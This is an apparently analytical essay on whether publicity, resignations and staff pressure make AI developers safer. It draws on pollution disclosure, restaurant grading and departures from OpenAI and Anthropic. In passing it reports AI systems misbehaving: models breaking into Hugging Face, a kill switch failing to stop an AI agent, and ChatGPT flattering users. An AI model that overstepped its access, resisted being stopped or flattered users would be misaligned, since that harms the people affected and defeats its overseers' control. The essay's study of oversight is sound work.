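Workplace rules often require cheap fixes such as guardrails. In *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied a case where taking more care was expensive. They chose 55 pollution lawsuits against leading US companies whose shares had dropped sharply around the time of the suit. They followed 146 other firms in the same narrow industries and compared them with firms in related industries.

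The rivals cut their chemical releases by 12.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Their return on assets also fell by 1.5 percentage points, mainly among those that made large cuts, which suggests that the cuts were costly. On average, the rivals did not expand at the sued company's expense and pollute more, an outcome Chen and colleagues had considered possible.

However, a lawsuit threatens a company with damages as well as bad press, so the study can't show that publicity alone would have been enough. None of the suits concerned carbon emissions, and the rivals' carbon emissions rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that firms may have accepted more of one kind of pollution to make it cheaper to reduce the other. Similarly, an AI developer criticized for one danger could respond by moving staff from work on another.

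How other firms respond also depends on the type of accusation. Chen and colleagues cite research by Robinson and others, which found that when shareholders sued companies over their environmental disclosures, other firms in the industry changed what they disclosed but not what they did. Accusing an AI company of breaking a safety promise may likewise lead its rivals to word their promises more carefully.

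### The US register of toxic emissions

Since 1987, US manufacturers have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limits on emissions. *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994.

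Publicity appears to have cost these companies money, and they seem to have responded by polluting less. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that both links were weaker among oil refineries.

Earlier studies wrongly treated each company's share price as separate evidence, even though every company's figures came out on the same day. If something unrelated pushed oil shares down that day, they would all fall together, making the effect look far more certain than it was. Once Bui corrected for this, the fall in oil companies' shares was no longer statistically significant.

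Refineries' toxic emissions fell largely because of ordinary regulation. They fell when refineries spent money to comply with legal limits on other air pollutants, and they were lower in states that had set their own targets for toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that the inventory most likely worked by giving state and local governments information they could use to regulate. Other industries may have responded differently, but the refineries show that improvements caused by regulation can easily be mistaken for effects of publicity.

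Companies could also look better without doing much about the worst dangers. They supplied the figures themselves, and the government checked only small samples of plants. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. Cohen (2001) points out in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that a company could move down the rankings by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier.

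### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards that showed each restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Restaurants with an A took in 5.7 per cent more revenue after grading began, while those with a C lost 1 per cent. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Supporters of grading elsewhere often cited that figure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades.

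Illness probably fell because a salmonella outbreak was fading when the cards went up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected data for a much longer period and found that a huge outbreak had hit Southern California just before grading began. The main cause was contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. Between 1997 and 1999, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 per cent in Los Angeles and by 46 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had changed nothing, they found the same benefit.

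In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. But the illness rate in Orange County, which had no grades, fell at least as fast as in Los Angeles. For their explanation to hold, the grades would have had to reduce illness as much in Orange County as in Los Angeles.

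Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, so the grades may have changed where people ate without making them much healthier. There is also some evidence that inspectors became more lenient, which would raise grades without making kitchens cleaner.

A study cited by Ho and colleagues concluded that report cards for heart surgery left people worse off overall, because hospitals could improve their results by choosing which patients to treat. An AI developer that chose its own safety tests could improve its results in much the same way.

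### Could publicity work this way for AI?

Publicity seems to work best when people can compare companies by a common measure, trust whoever does the measuring, see new results regularly and act on what they learn. AI development mostly lacks the first three conditions, though people can act to some extent on what they learn.

OSHA's inspectors counted violations of written rules that applied to every employer in a sector. AI developers choose many of their own tests, and even the shares of compute they report spending on safety are calculated from different totals. Mandatory reporting could make these shares comparable by requiring every company to use the same definitions. Cohen reports that environmental managers watched their competitors' figures closely to see who was ahead, so comparable figures might influence rivals even if the public ignored them.

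Companies could also game a common measure. If a law required developers to publish the share of compute they use for safety, they could relabel other research as safety or fund whatever safety work was easiest to count. Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability work would limit the relabelling. But the published share still wouldn't show whether the remaining safety research was any good, just as a total in tonnes doesn't show which chemicals a factory released. There is no agreed standard yet for what counts as safe enough in the most advanced models.

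Outsiders also need a reason to believe the results. AI companies report mostly on themselves, as polluters did to the inventory. Embedded evaluators could check these claims, but they depend on the companies for access. The auditors under the White House Accord will report to board committees. Inspectors who cannot publish their findings may still improve the company they inspect, but they cannot warn its rivals or the public. OSHA's releases influenced other employers because the same agency could inspect them next and name them in the newspaper. To have the same effect in AI, evaluators would need access to every frontier developer and the right to publish bad results without a company's approval.

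Companies can legitimately object that publishing everything could reveal trade secrets. An official at one firm told Cohen that he had reconstructed his own company's production process to within a few percentage points using only public data on emissions and permits. AI developers could fear that detailed reports on training and compute would expose their methods in the same way. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by publishing a verdict and keeping the underlying data private, as restaurant inspectors do when they post a grade.

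The lack of regular disclosure is the easiest gap to fill. Bui describes research on chemical companies which concluded that a single announcement might not affect investors, but repeated ones let them track a company's performance over time. The workplace evidence is less clear, because the effect of a single release lasted three years, but OSHA kept issuing others. Resignations and leaks come at irregular times and rarely cover the same facts twice. A law could require quarterly reports, but they would have to be published quickly. The toxics data took up to 18 months to appear, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the models a report describes.

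AI developers' own employees are unusually well placed to act on safety information. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are scarce and can easily move to a rival, which gives them the kind of bargaining power that seems to have mattered in Johnson's study. However, they have less at stake personally than a factory worker who demands a guardrail to protect their own hands, because most of the people an unsafe AI model could harm work somewhere else. AI customers are in a weaker position than restaurant diners, who could see a grade on the door and expected to avoid getting ill themselves. Better information from embedded evaluators or mandatory reports would help employees and customers choose, but it wouldn't give them a stronger reason to care about safety.

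Governments have that reason, and Bui's findings on refineries suggest that they may be the most important readers. If AI follows the same pattern, published reports would make developers safer mainly by helping legislators write rules, and much less by embarrassing the developers.

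## What a departure does to the company left and the company joined

Employees of AI developers can act on what they know about safety by resigning. When a safety researcher resigns, outsiders learn something about the employer, and the employer loses that person's work. Another developer often gains it. Sometimes the researcher starts a new company, which adds a competitor. Some of these effects can increase safety work while others reduce it, so a resignation that makes headlines may still reduce the total.

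### What a resignation tells outsiders

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led Superalignment, the team working on how to control AI smarter than people. A week later Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the resignations were strong evidence against the company because the two men gave up so much by leaving. For someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work. It had the best models to study, and an employee there could raise the alarm if one became dangerous. Salib reasoned that such a person would leave only if the company had stopped supporting safety work.

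Salib also considered the more innocent explanation that OpenAI had found the danger smaller than it had feared and no longer needed the team. But Leike had helped to invent the training method that made chatbots useful, and Sutskever had helped to create GPT-2. Both could have moved to prestigious, well-paid work on making models more capable, so they had no need to resign.

Salib's argument weakened somewhat within days, when Leike joined Anthropic in a role that Fortune (2024) called almost identical to the old one. Leike had therefore given up less by leaving than Salib assumed. Leike's public statement is better evidence than the resignation itself, because in it Leike complained specifically that the team had been "struggling for compute".

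How much outsiders can learn from a resignation depends on how often people resign for other reasons. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or neglectful. If a safety leader has a 30 per cent chance of resigning from a neglectful developer in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of resigning from a careful one, a resignation raises the probability of neglect from 50 to 75 per cent. If rivals' pay offers add 15 percentage points to both chances, the same resignation raises it only to 64 per cent.

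Senior people leave frontier developers for many reasons. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other prominent departures from OpenAI in 2026, including the heads of safety systems and ethics, but also the chief revenue officer, the chief marketing officer and the head of robotics. A departure alone is therefore weak evidence about safety, though a detailed complaint can be strong evidence.

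### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to a failing organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave may be the ones who would have complained most effectively.

Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the businesses most likely to complain had quickly switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so their managers didn't much care about the lost revenue, and nobody was left to put pressure on them. Hirschman thought public schools could suffer the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones. *The Burdens of Devotion* gives the example of a declining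 neighbourhood, where the residents who most value safety and good schools are often the first to leave.

A safety team could decline if its most worried researchers leave first, because those who remain will object less to the next risky decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, warned of groupthink among the remaining staff. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives.

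AI developers differ from the Nigerian railways in that they badly want to keep their researchers. The threat of exit can therefore strengthen voice, since a manager who has just lost two safety leaders has good reason to listen to the third. But this works only if the company values the people threatening to leave. Managers who want to release products faster may be relieved to lose someone who keeps asking for more tests.

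A departure also does less harm if the person's objections inside the company weren't working. Leike said the Superalignment team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Some worried people stay, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, who both warned publicly about extinction in September 2026 while keeping their jobs. So these companies still have employees who care about the risks, though the companies may have lost their most effective critics.

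### The arithmetic of a move

Suppose a researcher who does 1 unit of safety work a year changes employer. If the old employer finds a replacement half the time, and the replacement does 0.6 units a year, the company gets back 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 units on average, for a net loss of 0.7 units a year.

The new employer would otherwise have hired someone who does 0.8 units, so it gains only 0.2 units. The two companies together do 0.5 units less safety work than before.

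If the new employer had no other candidate, it gains the full unit. The net effect is then 1 − 0.7 = +0.3.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the old employer finds a replacement, *b* the replacement's output, and *a* the output of the person the new employer would otherwise have hired. The net effect is

(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p* × *b*) = *p* × *b* − *a*.

A researcher does the same work at either company, so a move raises total output only if the old employer's replacement adds more than the candidate the new employer rejected would have. A move is therefore most useful when the old employer can easily refill the job and the new one couldn't have filled it otherwise.

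This arithmetic covers only two companies. The rejected candidate may do safety work elsewhere, which would add as much as 0.8 units. The replacement may have left another safety job, which would subtract 0.3. If both happen and the candidate adds the full 0.8, the total change is −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0, because the same people are doing the same work in different places.

Safety work may also be worth more at one company than another. Suppose a unit of safety work is worth *w* times as much at the new employer as at the old one, perhaps because the new employer's managers act on the results. The net effect of the move is then 0.2*w* − 0.7, so *w* has to be at least 3.5 to break even. If the researcher doesn't displace another candidate, the net effect is *w* − 0.7, and the move is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.7. The same reasoning could favor staying at the less careful company, since it may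 have the most dangerous models and the fewest people working on their safety.

The example also leaves out influence over colleagues, any help the researcher gives to capability research, and the response of other companies. That response could easily determine whether the departure does more good than harm. Five developers could make up for a loss of 0.5 units by each adding a tenth of a researcher's work. A one in ten chance of prompting 5 extra units would also make up for it on average. Publicity can therefore justify a departure that looks harmful on staffing alone, but only if it leads companies to do more safety work.

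### The founding of Anthropic

The departures with the largest effect so far were those of a group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the founding as a split over safety. The group included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research; his sister Daniela, who had overseen its safety and policy teams; Chris Olah, who had led research into the inner workings of models; and Jack Clark, who had directed policy.

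The group also knew how to build large models. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan had worked on scaling laws, which predict how much better a model gets with more data and computing power. Their new company could therefore compete to build the most advanced models as well as study their dangers.

OpenAI kept more of its safety research than accounts of a split suggest. None of the seven people on its main alignment team joined Anthropic, though the team's leader also left OpenAI. Early in 2021 OpenAI hired Leike, who later led its alignment work. He was a very good replacement for at least part of what the company had lost, but it could not so easily replace the influence Anthropic's founders had had over research and policy.

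No rival publicly raised its safety spending in response to the departures during the first half of 2021. Anthropic had no product then, so it could not take customers from anyone, and few people outside the field had heard of the dispute. The departures had more effect through what Anthropic later became.

By 2026 Anthropic employed many safety researchers, but it had also become one of the strongest competitors in AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind.

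Armstrong and colleagues' race model illustrates how much an extra competitor could matter. In its two-team example with *e* = 1, where no team knows any team's capability, there is no risk of disaster. Adding a third team raises the risk to 33 per cent. The model treats the newcomer as no more careful than the others, which Anthropic's founders would dispute. It also assumes that no one else would have become the extra competitor if they had stayed, yet Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 without their help.

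The new company also gave safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI the option of moving to a rival with a similar mission and plenty of computing power. This made a threat to leave more credible, but it also made leaving easier, so OpenAI may have lost some of its internal critics.

No one can know whether Anthropic's founders would have made OpenAI safer by staying. Dario Amodei ran research there and would have had some power over its priorities. But in November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and failed, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. Senior critics inside the company could have lost their positions too.

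### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team almost as soon as Sutskever and Leike left, though it had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities but left for Anthropic about three months later, in August.

Other safety researchers also left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI were still there. He said those who left had not coordinated but were "individually giving up". His figure leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since. He also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work in other teams, and that OpenAI still had people working on the safety of its current models. Safety work therefore probably fell by less than the drop from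 30 to 16 suggests, though the company lost several experienced leaders.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October. Brundage said that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and wanted to publish more freely in the non-profit sector. OpenAI offered to support that work, and it disbanded Brundage's team and moved its members to other departments. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November.

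When a company dissolves a team after its leader leaves, it can lose more than one person's work. In the example, the old employer tries to fill the vacancy. If it abolishes the job instead, it loses the full unit, and the rest of the team may also lose time or a shared purpose. But a company may have good reasons to reorganise, and researchers spread across product teams may have more influence than they had in a separate team.

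OpenAI responded to the criticism. In May 2024 it set up a safety and security committee to advise its board, and it stopped enforcing exit agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, to the board. The next month Kolter became the committee's chair, and Altman left the committee.

The resignations probably influenced the committee, which was formed the same month. Having an outside expert as chair rather than the chief executive made it more independent. But a committee costs far less than a research team, and this one soon lost much of its safety expertise. Its original members included five employees below the chief executive. Within six months, two of them, Schulman and Weng, had left OpenAI, and a third, Aleksander Mądry, had moved from running its catastrophic-risk team to research on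 AI reasoning.

Anthropic, a rival, gained the most, hiring Leike in May and Schulman in August. Leike's new team would work on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, how a weaker model can train a stronger one, and how to automate alignment research. Superalignment had set out to do similar work, so at least some of its research continued at Anthropic. Fortune suggested that distrust of Altman was helping Anthropic recruit.

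Sutskever instead started another company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. The company advertised a concern with safety in its name, but it still aimed to build superintelligent AI. By November, the departures from OpenAI had strengthened an existing competitor and led to the founding of a new one.

The evidence that OpenAI's rivals spent more on safety because of the resignations is much weaker. Several developers made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, days after Leike left, but governments had been preparing the summit for months, so the resignations cannot explain why it took place. Anthropic hired two prominent researchers, but it was growing fast and might have hired other safety researchers if it had not hired these two.

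### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In his letter, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he referred to Anthropic only vaguely. Anthropic replied that it was grateful for his research but that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards, CNN reported.

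Two days later, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT because people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, assuming it had no ulterior motive. She feared that OpenAI could use this information to manipulate them. HeraldNet reports that she had lost faith in the company's willingness to support her work on the problem.

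Neither researcher named a rival as their next employer when announcing their departure. Sharma planned to study poetry in England. In the worked example, the old employer loses 0.7 units from such a departure and no other developer gains anything, so Sharma's departure could have increased safety work only through the response to the letter. Yet Sharma did not use the letter to ask Anthropic for anything that outsiders could later check.

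In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short, but it also held back its Mythos model until June. It attributed the delay to the model's hacking ability, a danger Sharma's letter had not mentioned.

OpenAI paused part of its training in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in explains the pause far better than Hitzig's essay about advertising, published six months earlier. OpenAI also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, which promoted the company's goal of making AI benefit everyone. But Platformer, a technology news site, reported this in the same week as Hitzig's essay, so OpenAI had probably decided to do so before she spoke out.

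No other developer publicly linked a change in its safety spending to either resignation. Two xAI co-founders left within 24 hours of each other that week, and at least five other employees announced they were leaving. The company gave no clear reason, though Musk said a reorganisation to speed up its growth had "required parting ways with some people". Commentators grouped these departures with Sharma's and Hitzig's, but the xAI departures are weak evidence about safety.

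Another case that week involved Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI had fired her, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CNN summarised. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that the firing had nothing to do with her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false". If the firing was punishment for her objections, it would discourage the remaining staff from raising their own, but the public accounts don't establish whether it was.

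### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. He was unusually well placed to judge how the company handled safety. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its frontier safety policy and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

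Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this guarantees failures, and that AI needs precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation, where one broken part or human mistake should not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent.

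He asked that developers rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that nobody build much more capable models until scientists learn how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI could make the first change by hiring people, but the second would require it to slow down, perhaps for years, while its rivals decided whether to do the same.

Robinson had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, the safety team was so busy with current models that it had little time for anything else. He concluded that companies also need incentives from outside. His problem differed from the one Hirschman described, because the pace of launches left him too little time to use voice, without anyone having to silence him. This suggests that even a talented replacement would have struggled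 to change the company.

Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, and said so openly. His essay gave readers much more to evaluate than Sharma's letter, since it described a practice and proposed alternatives. But it was still one insider's judgement, and most of the evidence that would confirm it, such as how often OpenAI put a launch date ahead of a safety concern, remains inside the company.

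OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving the monitoring that catches bad behaviour during training. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. All of this was under way by September, before Robinson left.

By early December 2026, less than two months later, Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and six companies had agreed to appoint outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement on auditors came from the White House Accord, which preceded Robinson's essay. Anthropic's delay followed so many other warnings and incidents that nobody can separate out his contribution. The essay may still matter if an auditor or a legislator takes up its proposals.

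### Where AI researchers move

Data on the wider job market show which companies gain and lose staff, but not how many of those staff work on safety. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic also kept 80 per cent of its recent recruits for two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

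SignalFire's researchers said some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to recruit from, but they still found the scale of the shift striking. The firm's newer *State of Talent Report* (2026) has no comparable figures for moves between frontier developers, so it can't show whether the pattern lasted.

Zeki Data, a British firm, published more recent figures in August 2026. It used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost. Nolan gives these results:

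| Developer | Hires for each person who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. A high ratio can mean that few people leave or that a company is growing quickly, and Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI. If each company's average growth rate since 2022 also held in 2025, departures that year were equivalent to about 7 per cent of Anthropic's start-of-year staff in these roles and about 21 per cent of OpenAI's. This rough estimate puts OpenAI's departure rate at about three times Anthropic's, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

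Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent joined one of three direct competitors: 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Meta received nearly as many as Anthropic, although it had no comparable reputation for caution, so concern about safety is unlikely to explain most of these moves.

Current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons for departures, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in AI competition. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up working on products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Safety researchers may care about different things, but the same offers of cash and shares are open to them.

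In January 2026, Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on how models respond to people with mental health problems, joined Anthropic, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026). The subject was especially sensitive for OpenAI after criticism that ChatGPT flattered its users. A move like this gives the new employer knowledge of a rival's failures as well as another researcher.

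New companies, even well-funded ones, can also lose people back to the developers they left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for her start-up, Thinking Machines, in July 2025. Six months later, three of its top executives left abruptly for OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher, Lia Guy, was following them.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that gained AI staff this way, the top tenth received 73 per cent of the moves in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. In the United States, though, about 27 per cent of the companies at the centre of the network of AI staff moves dropped out of that group each year, compared with about 10 per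 cent in the network for other jobs.

Li and colleagues also found that when a company became more central in this network by one standard deviation, its market value the next year was about 2.3 per cent higher, after they accounted for its number of AI workers, other staff and assets. New recruits may bring knowledge that raises a company's value, but a company's good prospects may also attract recruits.

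No systematic study has measured how the departure of safety staff affects safety spending. Li and colleagues' data end in 2022 and don't separate safety researchers from other AI workers, while Zeki and SignalFire counted people without tracking what they worked on. A proper test would compare teams that lost a leader with similar teams that didn't, and follow their staff and computing power for a year or more. Developers keep those numbers private, so the evidence consists of a few famous cases. These are a biased sample because they seldom include people who leave quietly.

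### Does joining a rival feed the race?

Some people in AI safety criticise researchers who leave one frontier developer for another. They argue that safety-minded people who join Anthropic so that a careful company will win are repeating the reasoning that produced OpenAI, whose founders also wanted a safer organisation to reach advanced AI first. Each new contender then needs investors and faster progress, and comes under the same pressure to cut corners.

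A safety researcher who changes companies may help the new employer compete, even without intending to work on capability, because alignment skills can make models more useful. The training method that Leike helped invent began as a way to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular products.

Defenders of these moves reply that a careful company is less likely to cut corners on safety if it is well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this. In the earlier example, a winning team with a lead of 0.3 ran a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If a group of researchers moves from the second team to the leader and takes 0.05 of capability with them, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent.

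But if the same group moves from the leader to the second team, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Salib described OpenAI as the leading developer in May 2024, so by this logic the moves to Anthropic that year made the race more dangerous. However, the model assumes that all teams care equally about safety. If Anthropic would use a lead to slow down and OpenAI would not, helping Anthropic catch up could still reduce the risk.

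Defenders of working at a frontier developer can also point out that much safety research needs the most advanced models, which only a few companies have. A researcher who leaves one of these companies without joining another may no longer be able to study the systems that matter most. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refused to work at a frontier developer, people who worry less would build the technology.

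The dispute is largely about whether a company's leaders will stay careful as the stakes rise. Anthropic's conduct gives both sides some support. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause alone, as critics would expect of a company in a race, but in November it delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. Robinson left to press for change from outside instead of joining another developer. This gives no competitor an advantage, but by the worked example's arithmetic OpenAI still loses 0.7 units of safety work, which his work outside would have to make up.

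## What staff can change while they stay

David Robinson left OpenAI partly because launches came so fast that its safety staff had no time to argue for anything else. Other employees of AI developers have stayed and complained, and some got what they wanted on a military contract, a chief executive and the terms of their own employment. Staff have been much less successful at getting a developer to spend more on safety.

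### Where the bargaining power comes from

An AI developer depends on people it can't quickly replace, and its rivals are eager to hire them, as the departures from Thinking Machines showed. A public quarrel with staff can also discourage recruits, so it may keep harming the company after it ends.

Suppose *n* employees threaten to leave unless the company meets a demand. Each would really go with probability *q*, each departure costs the company *v*, and meeting the demand costs *D*. The company does better to give in if

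*n* × *q* × *v* > *D*.

If 500 people threaten to leave, one in ten would actually leave, and each departure costs $2 million, the company expects to lose $100 million by refusing their demand. That is enough to make it end a minor contract, but not to make it accept a training delay that costs $1 billion. If the dispute becomes public, the company also risks the publicity cost *r* from the two-firm game, which adds to the left-hand side.

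A threat to leave is more believable when rivals would hire the staff making it, which raises *q*. A specific demand helps because managers can work out what it would cost, and everyone can see whether they have met it. Acting together raises *n* and protects the people involved. If a company could dismiss 20 people without much harm to itself, it could dismiss everyone who signed a 20-person petition, but only 2 per cent of those who signed a 1,000-person one.

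### Google and the Pentagon

In September 2017 Google won an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Intercept and Gizmodo revealed the deal the following March. According to The Intercept (2018), Google had tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google then published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

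Google's executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. If one in 20 of the signatories had left, Google would have lost about 200 people, and keeping the contract would have brought in up to $1.25 million a year for each person lost. Google may well have valued its engineers more highly than that. Only a dozen or so actually resigned, which could not have cost Google nearly as much as losing 200.

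Staff dissent probably would not have led Google to drop the contract without bad publicity as well. Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). More than 700 academics had also written to Google to oppose the contract, and universities train the researchers the company wants to hire.

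Google gave up less than the protesters asked for. It finished the contract, and Greene's division kept pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud deal. Google replaced the principles containing the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), so the pledge lasted less than seven years. Google's staff changed what their employer did for several years, but they didn't stop Maven. The Pentagon carried on with the programme and reportedly used it to choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

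They tried again in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The two campaigns, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, described them, went very differently:

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Over 4,000 | Close to 600, later about 1,000 |
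| Ways to organise inside Google | Mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed many of the lists and the network |
| Google's response | Let the contract lapse | Told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies now hoped AI could replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

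Google's employees also had less leverage because of its rivals. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so an employee who left in protest had fewer places to go. Anthropic had not, and the government had punished it by telling defence contractors to stop using its products, so Google could argue that refusing would be expensive. In the formula, *q* had fallen and *D* had risen.

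OpenAI's staff had somewhat more success with a similar contract. After employees protested and at least one senior employee resigned, Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The customer boycott also preceded his apology, so the change can't be credited to staff alone.

Some DeepMind employees in London want a more permanent form of pressure through union recognition. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members there voted to seek it, with 98 per cent in favour. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind staff around the world have also considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini.

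After talks with DeepMind's management failed, two unions asked a government arbitration body on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A union official said managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon in an office of about 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

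With a recognised union, employees would not have to gather new signatures for every dispute. But UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions (Semafor, *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize*, 2026), and most of the union's organisers' demands concern military use. A research strike would put more direct pressure on a developer because it would immediately slow capability work.

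### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

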